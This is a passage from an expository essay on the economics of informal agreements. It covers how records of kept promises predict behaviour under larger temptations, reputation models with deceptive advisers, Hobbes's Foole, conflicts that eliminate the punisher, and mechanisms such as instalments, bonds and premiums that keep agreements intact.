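The evidence on honesty covers only small sums. An employee who kept the fullest wallet gained $94, and a liar in Rennes could gain at most 20 euros in a round. Within that range, larger sums did not generally make people less honest unless they were sure that nobody could expose them. But a person with a fixed moral cost of $1,000 would act in all these tests just like someone who would never steal, and would still keep a bag containing $5,000. The same is true of a person with c = 0.9 and a fixed cost of $100, since her limit is also $1,000.

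The largest stakes in studies of fairness were about a year's income in poor villages, and at that level people were almost never willing to reject unfair offers. The share people give away starts to shrink at much smaller sums, no more than a month's salary.

*Golden Balls* offers the largest temptations. Its biggest jackpot was £100,150, and the contestant who stole it gained £50,075 more than she would have by splitting, or almost two and a half years of median earnings. That is a life-changing sum for a while, but not enough to retire on. Only 19 of the 287 finals were for more than £50,000, too few to tell whether cooperation starts falling again at the highest stakes. Running the show as an experiment would have cost £2.8 million in prizes alone, so researchers are unlikely to test much larger sums soon.

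## What does a record of kept promises show about a larger temptation?

Like these researchers, anyone who relies on an informal agreement lacks evidence about how people respond to larger temptations. A buyer may have seen a grower resist many small temptations to break their agreement, but never a large one. To predict whether she would resist a large one, he has to estimate the largest temptation she will resist.

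If a grower resists a temptation of 40, her breaking point is at least 40. If her breaking point stays the same, the buyer learns nothing more from seeing her resist 40 again. For the same reason, Valentine's Day prices gave only a lower bound on what the Kenyan growers' relationships were worth. To learn more from her record, the buyer needs to know how breaking points vary among growers.

Suppose there are three types of grower. One never reneges, another reneges for anything above 100, and the last reneges for anything above 30. The buyer then sees a grower keep ten promises against temptations of up to 40, some of them above 30. Bayes' rule tells him to multiply the probability of each type by the chance that such a grower would have kept all ten promises, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

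| Type of grower | Probability before | Chance of keeping all ten promises | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reneges | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Reneges above 100 | 30% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Reneges above 30 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The record rules out the last type, but the odds between the other two stay at 5 to 3 because both were certain to keep every promise. If the next temptation is 90, the buyer can now be sure that she will resist it, where before he would have put the chance at 80%. If it is 120, his confidence rises only from 50% to 62.5%, and another thousand promises kept at 40 would not raise it further. He would have learned as much from a single promise kept at 31 as he did from all ten.

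If breaking points vary continuously, the answer depends on how they are distributed. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 200, seeing someone resist a temptation of 40 raises the chance that she would resist one of 120 from 40% to 50%. If they follow an exponential distribution with an average of 50, the same observation raises the chance from 9% to 20%. A buyer who has never seen anyone face a temptation above 40 has little basis for choosing between these two distributions.

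### Honest advice from a hidden enemy

The growers in this example do not care what the buyer learns about them, but someone who plans to betray a partner may behave well in order to mislead. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who shares the decision maker's interests and always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are directly opposed. An enemy gives honest advice while the decisions are minor and deceives the decision maker once one is important enough.

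In each round, the adviser learns a fact that the decision maker does not know, and either tells him the truth or lies. He decides how far to rely on what she said, then learns the truth and revises his opinion of her. If he catches her in a lie, he knows that she is an enemy and ignores her from then on.

A version with two decisions and invented numbers shows why an enemy would wait. An investor must decide what share of his money to put into a mine that is equally likely to succeed or fail. His loss is the amount at stake times the square of his error, so if the mine fails, he loses the full amount if he invested everything and a quarter of it if he invested half. The first decision puts $1,000 at stake and the second $10,000. He thinks there is an 80% chance that his adviser is a friend rather than an enemy, who would gain whatever he loses.

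An enemy has no reason to be honest about the last decision. The investor knows this, so he puts in only 80% of his money if she recommends the second mine. If she is lying, he loses $6,400, or 64% of what is at stake. If she had already revealed herself as an enemy by lying about the first mine, he would ignore her advice on the second, invest half and lose $2,500. The first lie could cost him the full $1,000, because he expects even an enemy to be honest about the first mine. Lying at once would therefore gain her $3,500 in total, while waiting gains her $6,400.

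A friend is honest about the first mine because she wants the investor to choose well. But her honesty earns her no extra trust, because an enemy would have given the same advice. The investor still thinks there is an 80% chance that she is a friend.

If both decisions are worth the same, an enemy can gain more by lying early, and she lies about 83% of the time. Honest advice about the first mine then raises the investor's confidence in the adviser from 80% to 96%. A friend also benefits, because the investor follows her next piece of advice more closely. The investor can therefore learn a lot from honest advice if an enemy would probably have lied, but nothing if she would have waited for a bigger decision.

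Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study how to manage and exploit a source of secret intelligence, and note that building trust early and exploiting it later is typical in models like these. An opportunist may be more dangerous the better her reputation is. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, analyse an institution that makes regular public announcements, such as a health agency that wants people to take precautions even when the risk is low. The public thinks the agency may be committed to a fairly honest policy. If it is not, it usually lies more often as its reputation improves, and once its reputation is very high, it warns of danger every time. People still believe it because they think it is probably committed to the fairly honest policy. The range of reputations in which it always warns shrinks towards nothing as the agency becomes more patient.

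Some dishonest advisers are biased rather than hostile. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers advisers such as a broker who may have surplus shares to sell. Suppose an honest broker is right three quarters of the time, a biased one always recommends buying, and the client thinks the two types are equally likely. If the broker recommends a share and it rises, the client's confidence that the broker is honest falls from 50% to 43%, because a biased broker was more likely to recommend it. An honest broker may therefore advise against a share she believes is good, to protect her reputation and keep her influence.

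### Imitating a cooperative partner

A selfish player may imitate a cooperative one for most of a long game, even when both players know which round will be the last. Reasoning backward from that round implies that two selfish players should defect throughout. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that this no longer follows if one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat.

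Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1.5, and the cooperator loses 1. Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob is a tit-for-tat player, but he is selfish. If he defects after she has cooperated, she will know that he is selfish, and both will defect from then on. He can therefore gain at most 1.5 by defecting.

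Ann has good reason to keep cooperating, even though she thinks Bob is probably selfish. If 100 rounds remain, she can cooperate until he first defects and then defect in every later round. She then gains 100 if he is a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 if he is selfish, so she can expect at least 9. Bob can keep this cooperation going by playing tit-for-tat himself. That is worth at least 4.3 to him at that point, and he should play it as long as more than 72 rounds remain.

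In a game of 1,000 rounds, Ann could see 900 rounds of good behaviour and still think there is only a 10% chance that Bob is a tit-for-tat player, because a selfish player would have behaved the same way. Kreps and his co-authors point out that their limits are loose, so the imitation may last longer. Bob eventually defects because he has less and less future cooperation to lose, even though the temptation never grows in this example.

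The imitation can continue even if it fools nobody. If Ann knows that Bob is selfish but he is unsure whether she knows, he will keep imitating a tit-for-tat player, and she will pretend to believe him because she benefits too.

The result depends on what kind of doubt the players have. If Ann wonders only whether Bob enjoys mutual cooperation, and both know that she is selfish, they defect in every round. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the original reputation model in a laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

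### Noisy and incomplete records

In Sobel's model, an enemy can lie only once, because the truth always comes out and a friend is never wrong. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends the model to advisers whose own information is unreliable. An investor who receives a bad tip cannot tell whether the adviser lied or made an honest mistake. An opportunist can therefore mislead the market many times without anyone being certain that she is dishonest.

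Suppose an honest adviser is right 75% of the time, and an investor is 80% sure that his adviser is honest. A dishonest adviser who has the same information but lies half the time is right 50% of the time. After 40 tips with 20 right, the investor's confidence should fall to about 1%. But a dishonest adviser who lies one time in ten is right 70% of the time. After 40 tips with 28 right, his confidence should still be about 76%. She could save her few lies for the most important decisions while barely reducing her overall accuracy.

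A long enough record can still expose her. According to *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2012), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) showed that occasional cheating in noisy conditions almost surely reveals a strategic player eventually. Benabou and Laroque's result is compatible with this, because suspicion can keep growing without ever becoming certainty. But an investor may lose a lot of money before he has seen enough tips to expose her.

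A record is also less useful if the person it describes can edit it. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a long-lived player can erase past actions for a small loss in payoff. An opportunistic player then behaves as badly as the model allows, unrestrained by concern for its reputation. Online reviews that a seller can delete, or references that a job applicant selects, may show little more than that the person had some good ones.

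### When a long record is reassuring

A long record is more useful if temptations arise by chance and nobody chooses when to face them. Suppose a grower's weekly temptations are independent draws from one continuous distribution. After n weeks, the next temptation is as likely as any of the earlier ones to be the largest of the n + 1, so it exceeds them all with probability 1/(n + 1), or 1% after 99 weeks. If the grower has resisted every temptation so far and her breaking point has not changed, she will resist any temptation no larger than the largest so far. The buyer can use this rule without knowing her motives or the shape of the distribution.

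The rule is less comforting over longer periods. After 99 weeks, there is an even chance that the next 99 will bring a temptation larger than any so far, because the largest in all 198 weeks is equally likely to fall in either half. It may also be much larger. If the chance of a temptation exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size, one in four new records is at least twice the previous record.

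The rule also applies before anyone knows whether the grower kept her promises. In the earlier example, a florist made an irresistible offer in 1% of weeks. If the grower has gone 199 weeks without such an offer, the chance of a record temptation next week is 0.5% under the rule, but her chance of reneging is still 1%, because her clean record is partly luck. If the buyer instead starts out considering every weekly probability of reneging from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after n weeks of kept promises, Bayes' rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that she reneges next week, which is almost the same as the chance under the original rule.

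Long records are also more informative about people who sometimes waver. Suppose a grower who would renege above 100 also has a 5% chance of giving in to each smaller temptation. She would then have about a 60% chance of keeping ten promises. In the three-type example, ten kept promises would raise the probability that the grower never reneges to about 74%, and 50 would raise it to about 96%. A longer record doesn't help against someone who is deliberately building trust, because she will take care not to slip.

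All of this assumes that the distribution of temptations stays the same. Suppose a cashier has resisted temptations of up to $40 on each of 999 days, so by the rule, the chance of a larger one the next day is 1 in 1,000. Her employer then puts her in charge of the company's bank account, where temptations are spread evenly between $0 and $4,000. The chance that the next one exceeds anything she has resisted is now at least 99%, however long she worked at the till.

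The record itself often causes a change like this. Employers promote people who have proved honest in smaller jobs, and foreign buyers relied on Kenyan growers for more roses as successful deliveries accumulated. Greater power can also lower a party's breaking point if it no longer needs its partner as much. Leeds found that changes in a state's power strongly predicted whether it would break an alliance.

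### Better evidence than a longer record

Seeing a party resist a larger temptation is more informative than seeing it resist many small ones. In the three-type example, one promise kept at 110 would show that the grower never reneges. But in practice, some growers may keep a promise at 110 and renege at 200, and the buyer has to risk a real loss to find out. Starting with small stakes limits that loss but leaves the larger temptation untested.

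A patient enemy may pass even a demanding test. If there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend, an enemy waiting for the $10,000 decision is honest about any earlier decision worth less than about $3,900. She is certain to lie only if the earlier decision is worth at least $12,500, which is more than the $10,000 decision the investor is worried about. She behaves this way because she expects the larger decision, so a test is more useful when the person being tested believes she will not get a better chance to cheat.

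The buyer can also learn from what a grower tells him when keeping the agreement is expensive. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), an honest firm sees how costly it would be to supply high quality, then announces what it will do and does it. A grower who warns her buyer in January that she will sell elsewhere in Valentine's week tells him something about her breaking point while he still has time to find other roses. But a dishonest grower can promise to deliver and then not do it, so the buyer has to compare what she announces with what she does in weeks when keeping the agreement is expensive.

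How people behave when they think nobody is watching helps separate conscience from fear of losing the relationship. In the earlier example, the grower would feel $20 worth of guilt about cheating and has a $90 relationship to lose, so she resists temptations of up to $110. If she is sure that her buyer won't find out, she resists only up to $20. If a grower resisted $40 in apparent secrecy, that would show that something besides the relationship holds her back, though she might still give in to a larger secret temptation. Someone who suspects a test may also behave as if the buyer were watching. A grower who fails such a test can still be a good partner if the buyer can observe what matters to him.

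If the buyer knows the grower's motives, he can estimate her breaking point without waiting for a large temptation. If she cares only about money, he needs only her weekly benefit and her discount factor, so he can make the estimate before her first delivery. He can also update it when auction fees or her other opportunities change, whereas her past deliveries would reflect the old conditions.

Motives are hard to establish because people with something to hide will try to look like those without it. In Halac's model, a firm that was about to move away could make the same promises as one that intended to stay. Looking for someone who never reneges may also be a mistake. In *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), no type of player is bound to behave well, and even the type that others want to imitate changes its behaviour when the payoffs change. A buyer dealing with such a player would learn more by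 asking what the player now stands to gain and lose than by judging whether she is honest. The player herself may not know whether she is honest if she has never faced a comparable temptation.

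## What happens when breaking an agreement removes the party who would punish it?

Every punishment described so far needs someone who can still respond after the breach. A bankrupt buyer cannot stop buying from a grower who cheated him, and a defeated ally may be unable to retaliate. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes considers a man who could gain so much by breaking his word that he would no longer have to fear anyone.

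Hobbes's Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one is unjust, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when the benefit would let a man ignore "the power of other men". One of his examples is a prince who kills his father to take the throne. Hobbes compares this with a rule from the jurist Edward Coke. Under that rule, a rightful heir condemned for treason still inherits the crown, and his condemnation becomes void the moment he does.

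Hobbes rejects this reasoning. He says we should judge a breach by what the person breaking the agreement could foresee, so one that happens to succeed may still have been foolish. Without a government, he argues, nobody can survive by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in a group only if its members make a mistake, and he cannot count on that. A rebel who tries to seize a throne cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he did, he would teach others to overthrow him in the same way.

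*The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf, 2009) interprets Hobbes's reply to the Foole as an argument about repeated games, in which someone who breaks a covenant gains once and then loses the benefit of all future covenants. Vanderschraaf finds the argument inconclusive because it depends on what people know about each other. Gregory Kavka, quoted in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* (Robson, 2015), objects that breaking a covenant is rational if the risk of punishment is small enough and the gain large enough.

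Robson tries to defend Hobbes's conclusion by adding guilt to the argument. Robson argues that someone who habitually breaks covenants will either suffer from guilt or get used to it, and then cheat so often that somebody catches him. This argument is weaker for someone who plans to cheat only once, because he risks detection only once and has no time to grow careless.

Hobbes's point about allies also assumes that everyone stays vulnerable. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he claims that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. If that is always true, no crime can put a man beyond other people's power. But someone strong enough to defend himself alone loses little when others refuse to be his allies, and Hobbes's argument gives him no reason to keep his word.

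Plato had told a story about such a man two thousand years earlier. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king of Lydia and take the throne. Vanderschraaf points out that even the shepherd is not perfectly safe, since a blind assassin with sharp hearing might still kill him. A would-be usurper therefore has to estimate how likely the breach is to put him beyond punishment, and how long that protection would last.

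### Adding the chance of escape

Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, a defection also has a chance p of disabling the other player for good. If it does, the defector gets W in every later round. Otherwise the grim trigger leaves her with P, as before.

Her expected payoff in each later round is then pW + (1 − p)P, and she gains by defecting when

(T − R) + [pW + (1 − p)P − R] × d/(1 − d) > 0.

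The term in square brackets is negative in the ordinary constraint because a defector always loses by ending the relationship, but here it can be positive. If pW + (1 − p)P exceeds R, the defector gains both now and later, so she does better by defecting at every discount factor.

With W = 10, this happens when 10p + (1 − p) > 3, or when p is above 2/9, about 22%. The discount factor she needs in order to cooperate rises quickly as p approaches that level:

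| Chance of disabling the other player | Expected payoff in each later round | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 3.7 | None |

Above the critical chance, patience makes defection more attractive, whereas it usually encourages cooperation. When p is 30%, a defector expects 0.7 more in each later round than she would get by cooperating. Her total expected gain is 2.7 if d is 0.5, 8.3 if d is 0.9 and 71.3 if d is 0.99.

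She may even attack at an immediate loss. With p at 30% and d at 0.9, the improvement in her later payoffs is worth 6.3 points, so she would attack even if it left her 6 points worse off in the current round. A partner who watches only for unusually large one-time gains could miss this temptation.

A harsher penalty for failed attempts raises the critical chance, though no such penalty deters a player who is certain to succeed. If a player who tries and fails gets F in every later round, the critical chance is (R − F)/(W − F), which is 30% when F = 0 and 65% when F = −10. A larger prize requires a harsher penalty to keep the critical chance the same. If W rises to 100 and F stays at 1, the critical chance falls from 22% to 2%, and restoring it to 22% would take a penalty of about −25 in every later round.

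The calculation also assumes that victory lasts, while Hobbes's warning that a usurper teaches others to usurp implies that it does not. Suppose the winner gets 10 per round, but from the second round after the breach, a rival has a 20% chance each round of overthrowing her, which would leave her with 1 per round from then on. At d = 0.9, she now needs about a 55% chance of success for defecting to be worthwhile, compared with 20% if victory were permanent. At d = 0.99, defecting is not worthwhile even if success is certain, because she expects to spend most of the future deposed. Greater patience therefore makes defection more attractive only if the advantage is likely to last.

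### When a longer future makes conflict more likely

Economists who study war have found the same reversal. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that two rivals can waste more on conflict when they value the future more. They also waste more when they start with more resources, when those resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explain that each side may want to settle today's dispute peacefully but also knows that settling gives up the chance to win now and gain a permanent advantage.

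McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, reduce the problem to a game simple enough to test. Two sides compete for a prize worth 100 in every period, and each spends 30 on arms because it cannot trust the other to disarm. If they settle, they split the prize and each is left with 20. If either chooses to fight, each has an even chance of winning. The war destroys 30 of that period's prize, and the winner takes the other 70. The loser never recovers, so in each later period the winner gets the full 100 and spends nothing on arms.

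Fighting costs the two sides 30 between them in the first period but saves them 60 in arms in every later one. It pays when

60 × d/(1 − d) > 30,

or when d is above 1/3. If the game lasts only one period, each side expects 20 from settling and 5 from fighting. If d is 3/4, each expects 80 from settling and 155 from fighting.

Disarmament would be better than either. With no arms and no war, each side would get 50 a period, or 200 in total when d is 3/4. In an ordinary repeated game, the two could sustain disarmament by threatening to punish whoever rearmed. That threat fails here because a side that rearms and wins eliminates the opponent who would punish it.

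To test the prediction, McBride and Skaperdas recruited 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They avoided any mention of war and asked students to choose between "split" and "flip", the second being a gamble with the payoffs of a conflict. As the chance of another round rose, more of the students chose to gamble:

| Chance of another round | Students who chose conflict | Pairs who settled |
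|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 63% | 13% |
| 3/4 | 66% | 8% |

Dal Bó used the same continuation probabilities in his prisoner's dilemmas, where they made people more cooperative. Here, 39 of the 72 students chose conflict more often at both of the longer horizons than in the one-round game. Five never chose conflict and three always did.

Conflict barely increased between the two longer horizons, although the gain from fighting grew from 15 points to 75. Some students may have disliked the risk, and some misunderstood the game, since 27% chose conflict in the one-round version, where it lowered their expected earnings. Students chose only once per match, and that choice fixed the payoffs for every later round. They could not build trust by settling for a few rounds first, so the experiment shows how people respond to a lasting advantage but not whether an established relationship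 would have restrained them.

In the theory, war can break out even when the two sides are identical and neither is in decline, because peace is expensive to guard. If each side can choose how much to spend on arms, a longer horizon also makes them spend more. Suppose a war would destroy half of the current prize. The total at stake in the war is then worth 9.5 periods' prizes at d = 0.9, but 19.5 at d = 0.95, so both sides arm more heavily and peace becomes more expensive.

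By contrast, *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith et al., 2014), which builds on this experiment, argues that cooperation becomes more likely if the damage from a war grows with the amount of arms. Trade can help too, because a country that destroys its rival loses a trading partner. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022) find that larger gains from trade can reduce arming and make peace stable, depending on how destructive war is, how patient the countries are and how evenly they share resources.

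However, few wars eliminate the loser. A defeated state usually keeps some territory and people and may rearm within a generation, as Germany did after 1918. The models best fit cases where the winner can expect to stay in control, such as a civil war in which one side captures the state.

### War before the balance of power shifts

A party that expects its partner to escape punishment later has a reason to act first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed how this can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce that promise once the state is strong. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that several seemingly different explanations of war share this mechanism, in which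 power shifts too far and too fast for the two sides to compensate each other.

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) turned Fearon's model into an experiment. In each round, player A proposes how to divide a resource worth 1, and player B accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, both pay 0.2 and a lottery gives one of them the whole resource for as long as the game continues. B has a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but 30% in later rounds.

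If there is a 70% chance of another round after each one, B expects about 2.13 from fighting at once. If A offers him everything in the first round, B gets 1 now, but from the second round on A only has to offer him 0.24 per round to match what fighting would then be worth to him. Accepting is therefore worth 1.56 in total, which is less than fighting at once, so no first offer can prevent a fight. If the chance of another round is 30%, fighting at once is worth only 0.8, and B should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

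In general, B fights when

d × q₂ − q₁ > c(1 − d)²,

where q₁ and q₂ are A's chances of winning in the first round and afterwards, and c is B's cost of fighting. A larger shift in power makes the condition easier to satisfy, and so does a higher d.

Tingley assigned 36 students to each version and had them play the whole series of matches twice. In the first series, students rejected about the same share of opening offers in both versions. In the second, they rejected 63% when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. For offers of 0.7 or more, they rejected 61% and 35%, a gap much too large to attribute to chance.

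The students seem to have moved closer to the theory's prediction as they gained experience, but they remained far from it. The theory predicts that they would reject every opening offer in the long game and none in the short one. Many of the rejections in the short game are easy to explain, because A's average offer in the second series was 0.63, less than B could expect from fighting.

In Fearon's model, the two sides can avoid war if one can pay the other more than a single period's resource, for example by borrowing. McBride and Skaperdas note that such a payment would not prevent war in their model, because the cost of staying armed makes peace unattractive however the two sides divide the prize.

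### Allies who could be next

Hobbes thought that people would refuse to join a man who betrays his allies. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) gives a more precise reason why members of a ruling group may leave each other alone even when no law protects them. Anyone who helps eliminate a colleague has to consider who will be eliminated next.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl rule a country together, with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any group with more than half of the total strength can eliminate the others, and nobody can make a binding promise. Ben and Carl could get rid of Ann. But Carl is stronger than Ben and would then get rid of him too, so Ben refuses to take part. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason. All three survive, although each would like fewer rivals.

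This restraint depends on the balance of strength, not on anyone's honesty or patience, and it can vanish suddenly. If Carl's strength grows from 5 to 6.9, he still needs help to remove the others and cannot get it. At 7.1 he is stronger than Ann and Ben together and can eliminate both, even if he has behaved impeccably for years.

Great strength can also make someone a target. Suppose Dora joins the original three with a strength of 10. She is stronger than any two of them, so nobody can safely be her partner. The other three have a combined strength of 12, and they can eliminate her without fearing each other afterwards. Dora would be safer with less strength, or with more than 12.

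Something like this happened in Moscow after Stalin died in 1953. Lavrentiy Beria controlled the secret police, and within months his colleagues had arrested and shot him. The leaders who lost later power struggles, including Malenkov, Molotov and Khrushchev, were not killed. This fits the theory, though the Soviet leadership may also have been tired of killing after Stalin.

The model assumes that everyone knows how strong the others are and reasons correctly about who would be next. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin defeat Trotsky in the 1920s, when Stalin seemed the less dangerous of the two, and Stalin had them both shot in 1936.

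### How dictators escape their allies

Stalin took more than a decade to reach that position. Svolik (2009), in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, models how a ruler can get there gradually. A dictator starts out sharing power with allies who can threaten him with a coup. He can take a little more power at their expense, for instance by putting loyal officers in key posts, and they see only hints of what he is doing. Because a coup is dangerous to attempt, they may not respond to a small or merely suspected breach.

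Each step the dictator takes unpunished makes the next coup less likely to succeed. If he survives long enough, his allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik calls the earlier stage contested autocracy and the later one established autocracy. This route is harder to detect than the Foole's because no single breach has to be large enough to disable the punishers.

His data show that the early threat is real. Government insiders removed about two thirds of the roughly 300 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War. The rest lost power through popular uprisings, public pressure for democracy, assassinations or foreign interventions. The count leaves out rulers who were secure enough to die in office, such as Stalin and Mao.

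Svolik also finds that the longer a dictator has ruled, the less likely he is to fall to a coup. This is what we would expect if surviving rulers gradually free themselves from their allies, but the same pattern could arise without any ruler growing stronger. Suppose half of all new dictators face a 20% risk of a coup every year and the other half face a 2% risk. The average risk in the first year is 11%. After ten years, coups have removed most of the high-risk dictators, and the average risk among the survivors is about 4%. A falling risk therefore supports Svolik's theory only weakly unless other evidence, such as purges of rivals or control of the army, shows that particular rulers were gaining power.

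### Debtors who can do without their lenders

A party can also escape punishment without harming the punisher if what it keeps from the breach replaces what the relationship provided. *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) makes this argument about countries that borrow abroad. It shows that a country's desire to borrow again in bad years cannot by itself support lending if the country can save its money abroad after a default. Many economists had assumed that this desire was why countries repay.

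Suppose a country's income alternates between $80 billion in bad years and $120 billion in good ones. It borrows $20 billion at 10% interest in each bad year and repays $22 billion the year after, so it can spend $100 billion in bad years and $98 billion in good ones. Then, in a good year, it refuses to repay, and no bank will ever lend to it again. It deposits $18.2 billion of the unpaid $22 billion abroad at the same interest rate, which gives it $20 billion to spend in the next bad year. If it makes the same deposit every good year, it can still spend $100 billion in bad years, and it can spend $101.8 billion in good years instead of $98 billion.

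Default leaves the lenders as rich and as united as before, but their threat to stop lending no longer deters the country because it can now insure itself. When its income is unpredictable, it can buy insurance with the money it keeps by defaulting, paying in advance so that nobody has to trust it. The ordinary constraint treats a party's outside option as fixed, but here the breach pays for a better one. Lenders who foresee this will not lend. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that creditors must rely on direct sanctions, such as interfering with the debtor's trade.

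Countries do borrow large sums, so economists have looked for what the argument leaves out. Kletzer and Wright (2000), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, questioned whether a defaulter has anywhere safe to put its money. If no court can make a country repay a bank, perhaps no court can make a foreign bank return the country's deposit either. When neither side can commit to keeping its promises, the country cannot easily replace its lender, so the threat to end the relationship again gives it some reason to repay.

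Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt: Partial versus General Reputations*, replied that a default may damage more than a country's credit. If other partners take it as evidence that the government is untrustworthy, the country may lose relationships that savings cannot replace. The argument fails if those partners instead think that the government treats foreign banks differently from everyone else.

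Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009) showed in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* that the fear of losing access to credit can sustain borrowing when interest rates are low enough, even if defaulters can still save. At a rate of zero, the country in the example would repay $20 billion after each bad year. A defaulter would have to deposit the same $20 billion to be ready for the next bad year, so it would gain nothing by switching from borrowing to saving.

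## What keeps agreements intact when temptation grows?

Lenders who foresee a default can refuse to lend, but then neither side gains. People who expect a large temptation often change the deal instead. They can reduce what someone would gain by reneging or increase what that person would lose, sometimes by involving people outside the agreement.

### Shrinking the temptation

Suppose a buyer orders $20,000 worth of roses for a festival and will pay after delivery. If the grower ships them all at once, the buyer can keep $20,000 by refusing to pay. If she ships $2,000 worth at a time and waits for each payment before sending more, the buyer can never keep more than $2,000.

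If the two parties have no other business together, the buyer has no reason to pay for the last instalment. Because both can foresee this, the agreement also fails at each earlier instalment, back to the first, as in a game with a known last round.

A little conscience can stop this unravelling. Suppose cheating would make him feel $20 worth of guilt, and he earns a 25% profit on roses he pays for. He would then pay for a last shipment of $20. He would also pay for a $25 shipment before it, because cheating then would also lose him the $5 profit on the last one. Each shipment can be 25% larger than the one after it, so 25 shipments are enough for the whole order if the shipments follow each other quickly.

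States often reduce their weapons or withdraw their troops in phases for a similar reason. But some things, such as secrets, are hard to hand over in parts. Instalments can also backfire if each one strengthens the recipient, as when a country gives up its border forts one by one.

Like a change of ownership, moving the right to decide can shrink the temptation. Suppose a cinema and a film distributor share ticket revenue. Dropping a fading film early would gain the cinema $3,000 and cost the distributor $1,000, so the two should agree to drop it. Dropping a popular film would gain the cinema $2,000 and cost the distributor $5,000, so they should agree to keep it. The cinema would be tempted by $2,000 to drop a popular film if it had the right to decide, while the distributor would be tempted by only $1,000 to keep a fading one. When the relationship is worth $1,500 to each, the agreement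 holds only if the distributor decides.

The cinema could keep the decision if the two sides adjusted the terms afterwards. If the distributor promised $500 for keeping a popular film, the cinema's temptation would fall to $1,500, which it can just resist, and the distributor would gain only $500 by withholding the payment. *Relational Adaptation Under Reel Authority* (Barron, Gibbons and colleagues, 2020) found signs of such rewards in the contracts between film distributors and an exhibitor that decided whether and when to show each film. The parties often renegotiated their revenue shares after a film had finished its run, in a pattern consistent with distributors rewarding decisions that had benefited both sides. However, a distributor with no more films to offer that exhibitor has little reason to pay the promised reward.

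When the parties can measure what has changed, they can write the adjustment into the contract, as coffee mills and buyers do with indexed prices. Cartels can adapt without a contract by cutting their prices in booms.

### Raising the cost of reneging

If a grower whose relationship is worth $90 deposits $500 that she would forfeit by reneging, she would resist temptations of up to $590. But if the buyer holds the deposit, he can keep it by falsely accusing her of a breach. This increases his temptation to cheat by the same $500, so together they are no better protected than before.

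A hostage avoids this problem if it is precious to the giver and nearly useless to the holder, as a king's son might be. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied the idea to business, where such commitments mainly accompany specialised investments that a firm cannot undo. A supplier that builds a machine suited to one customer has something to lose if the relationship ends, and the customer can reassure the supplier by taking a similar risk. Pakistan's deployment of soldiers to Saudi Arabia in 2026 may have worked this way, since Pakistan would have found it hard to stay out of a conflict if an attack killed its troops.

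A bond held by a neutral party can deter a breach even when the breach would disable the victim. In the earlier game where defecting had a 30% chance of disabling the other player, a defector with a discount factor of 0.9 could expect to gain 8.3 points. A larger bond would deter her, as long as she could not overpower its holder too. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bond would have to exceed 71 points, which may be more than she owns.

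A buyer can also pay a premium to make the relationship more valuable to the grower. To resist a one-time gain of $2,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, the grower needs a weekly benefit of about $20 instead of $10. The extra $10 costs the buyer a tenth of a cent per stem on 10,000 roses. At a discount factor of 0.9, she needs $222 a week, which adds about two cents per stem. Buyers in Brown, Falk and Fehr's laboratory market paid such premiums and got better quality. Watson notes that Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) found the same logic in employment, where a high wage gives workers a reason to work hard. But the buyer has to pay the premium every week, even if large temptations are rare, and it reduces what he gains by continuing the relationship.

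Postponing rewards can strengthen an agreement without increasing their present value. For a grower with a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of $10 a week starting now is worth $100, and she resists temptations of up to $90. If the buyer instead gives her nothing extra for ten weeks and $28.68 a week after that, the promise is still worth $100 today, but the largest temptation she will resist starts at $100 and rises to $258 by the tenth week. Thomas and Worrall (2014) call this a growing carrot in *Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information*.

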